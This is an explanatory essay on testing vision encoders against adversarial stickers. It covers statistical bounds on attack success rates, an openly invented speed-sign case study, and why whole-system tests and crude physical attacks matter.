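Suppose an attack fails in all of $n$ independent trials. If its true success rate is $p$, the chance of this is $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ that remains compatible with the result at 95% confidence satisfies

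$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If none of 300 attack trials succeeds, the 95% upper confidence bound on the attack's success rate is about 1%. One success would raise it to about 1.6%. Lowering it to 0.1% would take 3,000 trials without a success. The bounds for zero successes follow the rule of three, which divides 3 by the number of trials. FIDO Alliance's *Biometrics Requirements v4.1* (2025), a set of certification rules for biometric products, includes a table based on this rule for false acceptances.

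The trials used to estimate an attack's success rate have to be independent. If the frames within a drive are nearly identical, 300 video frames from ten drives past a sign are closer to ten trials than to 300. If the attack fails in all ten trials, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence.

The bound also applies only to what the testers tried. If they divided the 300 trials equally among 20 stickers, each sticker had 15 trials, and the bound for any one sticker is 18%. To show that even the most effective sticker succeeds at most 1% of the time, they need about 300 trials of each sticker, all of them failures, or 6,000 trials in total.

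Untested stickers are an even bigger problem. Suppose a program generates stickers at random, and 300 of them are tried once each and all fail. A random sticker from this program then succeeds at most about 1% of the time. But if an attacker generates 10,000 stickers, up to about 100 of them could work every time without contradicting the test. He can look for one of these on his own copy of the car and use only that one, so the 1% limit, which assumes a sticker picked at random, doesn't apply to his attack.

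### An invented example

Suppose a company wants to read speed-limit signs with a frozen public encoder and a linear head. All figures in this example are invented. The attacker has the encoder but not the head, and can cover up to 10% of a sign with stickers. The most dangerous error is for the car to accept a 30 sign as 80. The company sets its pass/fail limits before it runs any tests.

| Test (invented figures) | Limit | Result |
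|---|---|---|
| Breakaway risk on 10,000 road pictures | 0.1% | 0.02% |
| Attacked 30 signs with embeddings nearer to every 80 sign than to their own originals | 1% | 14% |
| 30 read as 80 by encoder and head, worst of all attacks | None | 12% |
| 30 read as 80 in single pictures, best sticker, real camera | None | 9% |
| 80 accepted by the whole car, best sticker, 300 runs | 1% at 95% confidence | 6 runs |

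The encoder passes the first test easily and fails the second badly. There is no contradiction, because breakaway risk is an average over all pairs of pictures. Suppose the collection contains 100 pictures of 30 signs and 50 of 80 signs. Fourteen of the 30 signs end up nearer to all fifty 80 signs. Each of the fourteen is then nearer to about 0.5% of the collection, and their total contribution to the average is

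$$\frac{14 \times 0.005}{10{,}000} = 0.0007\%$$

The most dangerous confusion in the product hardly affects the figure.

The whole car also fails, since six successful attacks in 300 runs are compatible with a true success rate of up to 3.9%. The engineers add a rule that the car never accepts a speed limit higher than the one in its map. They design new stickers with the rule in mind and repeat the 300 runs on ordinary roads. No attack succeeds this time, so the car meets its limit on the rate of successful attacks.

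The encoder hasn't changed, though, and still confuses 30 with 80, so the car now relies entirely on the map to catch the error. The engineers therefore look for places where the map gives 80 but the sign gives 30, such as roadworks with a temporary limit. On a test track laid out as roadworks, the car accepts 80 in 3 of 20 runs. If the true rate were 1%, the car would accept 80 three or more times in only about one in a thousand such tests.

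The company rejects the encoder for this product, though it would have sold the car if it had looked only at the 300 runs on ordinary roads. It can fine-tune the encoder on attacked pictures of signs or choose another one, and then go back to step 2.

### Does only the whole system matter?

An evaluation should measure how the car behaves as well as how far an embedding moves, because the car's behavior is what can injure a passenger. Gilmer and colleagues argue that engineers have to build cars that can cope with a missing stop sign anyway, since signs blow over in storms and some junctions lack the signs they should have. A car that can do this is also less vulnerable to an adversarial sticker on a stop sign.

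The final decision should rest on the whole system, but system tests are too slow and expensive to cover every road, so somebody has to choose where to run them. In the invented example, the engineers chose the roadworks because of the encoder's result. Measuring a shared encoder can also reveal a problem to every company that uses it, whereas a crash test of one car provides little information about a different car with the same encoder. False signs are a harder case than missing ones, because a car that copes well without a sign may still obey a false one.

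### Do pixel budgets describe real attackers?

Real attackers mostly don't need changes that are indistinguishable from the original. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system whose attacker would need such a change and found no convincing example. Someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over or put a bag on it, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. Someone who has to get past both a face camera and a guard would do better with a good prosthetic mask than with printed glasses that fool only the camera.

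Some attackers do benefit from changes that people don't notice. A passport clerk compares the submitted photograph with the applicant, so a forger who alters the picture has a reason to keep the change subtle. A sticker that drivers ignore may also stay on a road sign for weeks, whereas a crew would come to repair a sign that had been knocked down.

These are exceptions, and a better reason to use pixel budgets is that they are a convenient way to measure robustness. Tests based on them take little compute, work on any encoder, and give results that researchers can compare. A company can use them in steps 2 and 3 to choose between encoders, as long as it doesn't present the score as protection against stickers. The physical tests should also include crude attacks, because there is little point in optimising a sticker if a bag over the sign makes the car drive through the junction.

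### Is a stable embedding necessary or sufficient?

Stable embeddings are neither necessary nor sufficient for a system to behave correctly under attack. A large change in an embedding may not affect the output of the head that reads it, and an encoder that gave every picture the same embedding would be perfectly stable but useless. Even a useful encoder with very stable embeddings can't help if the car's planner doesn't respond to a road sign.

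With a fixed linear head, a correct prediction will stay correct if a certificate proves that the embedding moves less than its distance to the nearest decision boundary. That distance varies between images, so a single limit on embedding movement for every encoder and product would reject some safe systems and approve some dangerous ones. A company should set the limit only after training the head and measuring those distances, and it must measure them again whenever the head changes.
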